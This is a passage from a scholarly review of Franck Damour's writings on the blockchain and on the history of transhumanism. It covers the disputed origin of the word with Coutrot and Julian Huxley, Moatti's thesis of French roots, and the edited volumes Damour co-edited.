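The argument is ingenious, but its main example has a simpler explanation. Cryptographers routinely define a secure protocol by imagining a perfectly trustworthy third party and then asking whether the participants can get the same result without one. Szabo may have called this party God to make the definition vivid. Damour is careful not to read much into terms such as "genesis block" without asking the people who chose them, and he admits that he cannot explicitly tie Szabo or Nakamoto to any millenarian tradition. That leaves a resemblance between old theological problems and new technical ones, which is interesting whether or not anyone at the time intended it.

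*The First Blockchain* also contains Damour's only known remarks on artificial intelligence since 2018, which are brief. He cites the excitement over every piece of AI news as a sign that people still enchant their machines. He also writes, following the scholar of religion Robert Geraci, that the apocalyptic hopes once attached to space travel reappeared in AI research. The article appeared in a 2023 issue of *Éthique, politique, religions* on the ethics of AI, *L'éthique de l'intelligence artificielle à travers les dispositifs et les pouvoirs*, but its subject is the blockchain. Other contributors dealt with bias and automated moderation. Damour discusses AI in no known article or interview from 2025 or 2026, and his opinion of today's systems cannot reliably be inferred from what he wrote about the Singularity in 2015.

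### When transhumanism began

The extropians are a convenient starting point for a history of transhumanism because they had a name, a charter and members. Historians who prefer an earlier date are usually dating something other than an organized movement, such as the word or the idea.

In the 2015 essay, Damour gives transhumanism two births. The first was among left-wing scientists in Britain in the 1920s. J. B. S. Haldane predicted in 1923 that people would improve the species by selection and by growing embryos outside the womb, and J. D. Bernal speculated in 1929 about brain implants and the settlement of space. They knew the biologist Julian Huxley, who shared their hopes for a reformed eugenics, free of class prejudice. The second birth was in the 1960s and 1970s, mostly in California. Robert Ettinger launched the cryonics movement, and the essayist F. M. Esfandiary renamed himself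 FM-2030 because he expected a new humanity around 2030. Damour treats Huxley as the link between the two births because he credits him with the word "transhumanism". But he adds that Huxley called on people to surpass themselves while remaining human, an idea closer to personal and cultural development than to the present movement.

A year later, the historians Dard and Moatti (2016) showed in *Aux origines du mot 'transhumanisme'* that the word was older. They found it in a talk that the French engineer Jean Coutrot gave on 28 May 1939 at Pontigny, a former abbey where he organised discussions. Eleven days earlier, an Algiers newspaper had announced that the programme would include a "Précis de Transhumanisme". Huxley's first known use of the word was in a 1951 lecture. Many writers date it to 1927 because they confuse the first edition of one of his books with the enlarged 1957 edition.

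Coutrot wanted to organise the economy and society on rational lines, and he used his new word loosely. It could mean bringing different psychological types together around the truth, continuing human evolution with help from future "human sciences", or a view that included all existing kinds of humanism. Only the evolutionary sense resembles the modern one. He was proud of the word and called it an "indispensable neologism" in a letter to the surgeon Alexis Carrel.

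Coutrot was also a friend of Julian Huxley's brother, the novelist Aldous. The word may have passed through Aldous from Coutrot to Julian, or from Julian to Coutrot. Dard and Moatti doubt that anyone will settle this. They also point to the Jesuit palaeontologist Teilhard de Chardin, whose writings Coutrot admired and who wrote in 1949 of people's chance to "trans-humanise" themselves. The discovery corrects Damour's essay on the word. It affects his account of transhumanism's two births less, because Haldane and Bernal had published their predictions in the 1920s without giving them a name.

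Moatti (2020), in *Aux Racines du transhumanisme*, went further and argued that transhumanism had French roots between 1930 and 1980. He devoted chapters to Carrel, Teilhard, the biologist Jean Rostand and Coutrot, whose ideas he presented as "a first transhumanism" of a philosophical and social kind. His definition covers any discourse that describes or implies another kind of human being, whether the writer welcomes it, fears it or merely mentions it. Deprez (2020), in *Une histoire française du transhumanisme*, a review published that June, found the thesis debatable. Deprez objected that so broad a definition would make even the Pythagoreans and the Gnostics transhumanists, since they too imagined a new kind of human being.

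The objection is sound, though Deprez concedes that Moatti keeps to a well-defined period in practice. The obvious remedy is to require that the new human being come about through science and technology. This excludes the Pythagoreans, but it also means that Coutrot, who has the best claim to the word, may not have been a transhumanist in the modern sense, because he relied mostly on psychology and social organisation.

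Deprez also thinks that Moatti judges present-day transhumanism too much by its libertarian wing and ignores the social-democratic "technoprogressives", whose plans to share enhancement with everyone resemble Coutrot's. If he is right, the French thesis is stronger than Moatti made it, at least as a comparison. To establish that transhumanism has roots in Coutrot's work, a historian would also have to show that later activists read him, and after his death in 1941 people remembered him mainly for his supposed part in the "synarchy" conspiracy.

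### The edited volumes

Damour worked with both sides of this discussion. He, Deprez and Doat edited *Généalogies et nature du transhumanisme* (2018), a survey of the debate published by Liber in Montreal. In *L'homme augmenté en Europe* (2021), a 248-page volume on the interwar years published by Hermann in Paris, Damour, Dard and Doat present the "augmented man" as an idea shared across Europe, and as both a dream and a nightmare. They collect the names that writers gave him, including Teilhard's "ultra-human" and the "minotaur" of the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, and argue that such figures do not fit neatly under eugenics, technocracy or the totalitarian "new man". Dard was already an expert on the period, having written a biography of Coutrot.

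Dard later drew on the volume for an article in Revue Politique et Parlementaire. His examples include artificial limbs that let wounded veterans work on assembly lines, and the operations of Serge Voronoff, a Russian doctor in Paris who grafted tissue from monkeys' testicles into several thousand men in the hope of rejuvenating them. Voronoff said that he might one day produce a "super man". Dard warns against treating these years as the source of present-day transhumanism. The word has had several meanings, the available techniques have changed, and modern transhumanists, among them the philosopher Nick Bostrom, have their own reasons for claiming distinguished ancestors. The warning applies both to Damour's idea of a first birth and to Moatti's idea of French roots. Damour also calls the 1920s the movement's "prehistory" in the essay, a more cautious term that fits the warning better.

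*Le transhumanisme : une anthologie* (Hermann, 2020), which Damour edited with Deprez and the philosopher of technology Alberto Romele, is probably the most useful of the collections for other researchers. According to the bookseller's description, its texts come from some thirty years of transhumanist writing and include academic articles, pieces from obscure magazines and others that existed only online. The writers are novelists, philosophers and activists, a mixture the editors wanted to bring out. The book also includes commentary, such as Dorthe's ten-page *La Déclaration Transhumaniste* (2020) on the movement's common charter, which he calls its "fragile matrix". The anthology lets French readers check what transhumanists actually wrote, which is valuable after the misattributed quotations in Damour's first essay.

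Damour and Doat also edited *Quand le transhumanisme interroge*, whose tone differs from the essay's. According to the publisher's synopsis, reproduced by Blackwell's, public controversy has hardened opinions at the expense of nuance, with alarmed critics attacking a straw man and promoters painting a flattering portrait. In 2015 Damour had told general readers that transhumanists cared only about increasing individual power, a judgement that would fit poorly in this book. But the synopsis describes a joint project, so it does not show that he had withdrawn that judgement. No independent reviews of the edited volumes were found, and Dard, who draws on the interwar book, co-edited it.
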